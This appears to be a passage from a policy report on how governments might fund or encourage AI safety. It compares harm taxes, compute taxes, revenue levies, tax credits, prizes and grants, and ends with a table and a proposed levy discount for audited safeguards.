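Economists' usual remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm that falls on other people. In the worked example with λ at 0.25, a hasty release does harm of 60 and the firm already pays 15, so the tax would be 45. The firm would then pay for all the harm its haste causes, and would choose to be careful. Rehse and Valet count product liability as a tax of this kind because it charges developers for harm that has happened. A tax collected in advance would have to be based on possible harm.

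Nobody can measure that accurately. For the $1 trillion disaster in the earlier example, the right charge is $10 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000, but $1 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. A carbon tax partly avoids this difficulty because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But two AI models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

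A government could tax computing power instead, which is much easier to measure. This would give developers a reason to train smaller models or move abroad, but no extra reason to add a good filter, because they would pay the same tax with or without one. Basing the tax on test results would reward safeguards, but it would also reward developers for running weak tests.

A levy on AI developers' revenue could fund public research on AI safety without requiring officials to estimate harm. At recent revenue rates, a 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $73 million a year. The money could support research that no single company wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too, a problem that also appears in Tsoy's model of safety investment. Officials would only have to check revenue, though companies might try to book some of it abroad. The levy would do little to make developers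 more careful, because they would pay the same rate whatever they released. They might even cut their own safety research if the public programme replaced it.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | Cost to the public | Effect on the speed of release | What officials must measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions in contracts | Higher prices or fewer bidders | A delay if tests come first | Whether suppliers comply | Governments buy AI, but the Pentagon has pressed for fewer limits |
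| Tax credit for safety research | Lost revenue, partly for work already planned | Little | Which research is new safety work | Proposal |
| Tax credit for customers | Possibly billions of dollars a year | Developers may wait for a certificate | Whether a product is safe | Proposal |
| Prizes | Little until someone succeeds | Little for the largest developers | Safety and usefulness | Tried for cyberdefence; the ZEW plan is a proposal |
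| Research grants | Paid even if the work fails | None directly | Quality of the research | In use on a small scale |
| Tax on expected harm | None; raises money | Slows risky releases | Chance and size of the harm | Proposal |
| Research levy | None; raises money | Almost none | Revenue | Proposal |

The existing trials are small. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded $8.5 million to three teams whose AI systems found and repaired software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research the same year. Both pay for useful work, but neither changes how much a frontier developer earns by releasing a model early.

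A tax on expected harm would change companies' incentives most directly, but it would require officials to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is the estimate they are least able to make. A levy with a discount for audited safeguards would be a workable compromise. A levy of 1% of revenue would cost OpenAI about $400 million a year, and a 50% discount would save it $200 million of that. Auditors would still have to check the safeguards, but nobody would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
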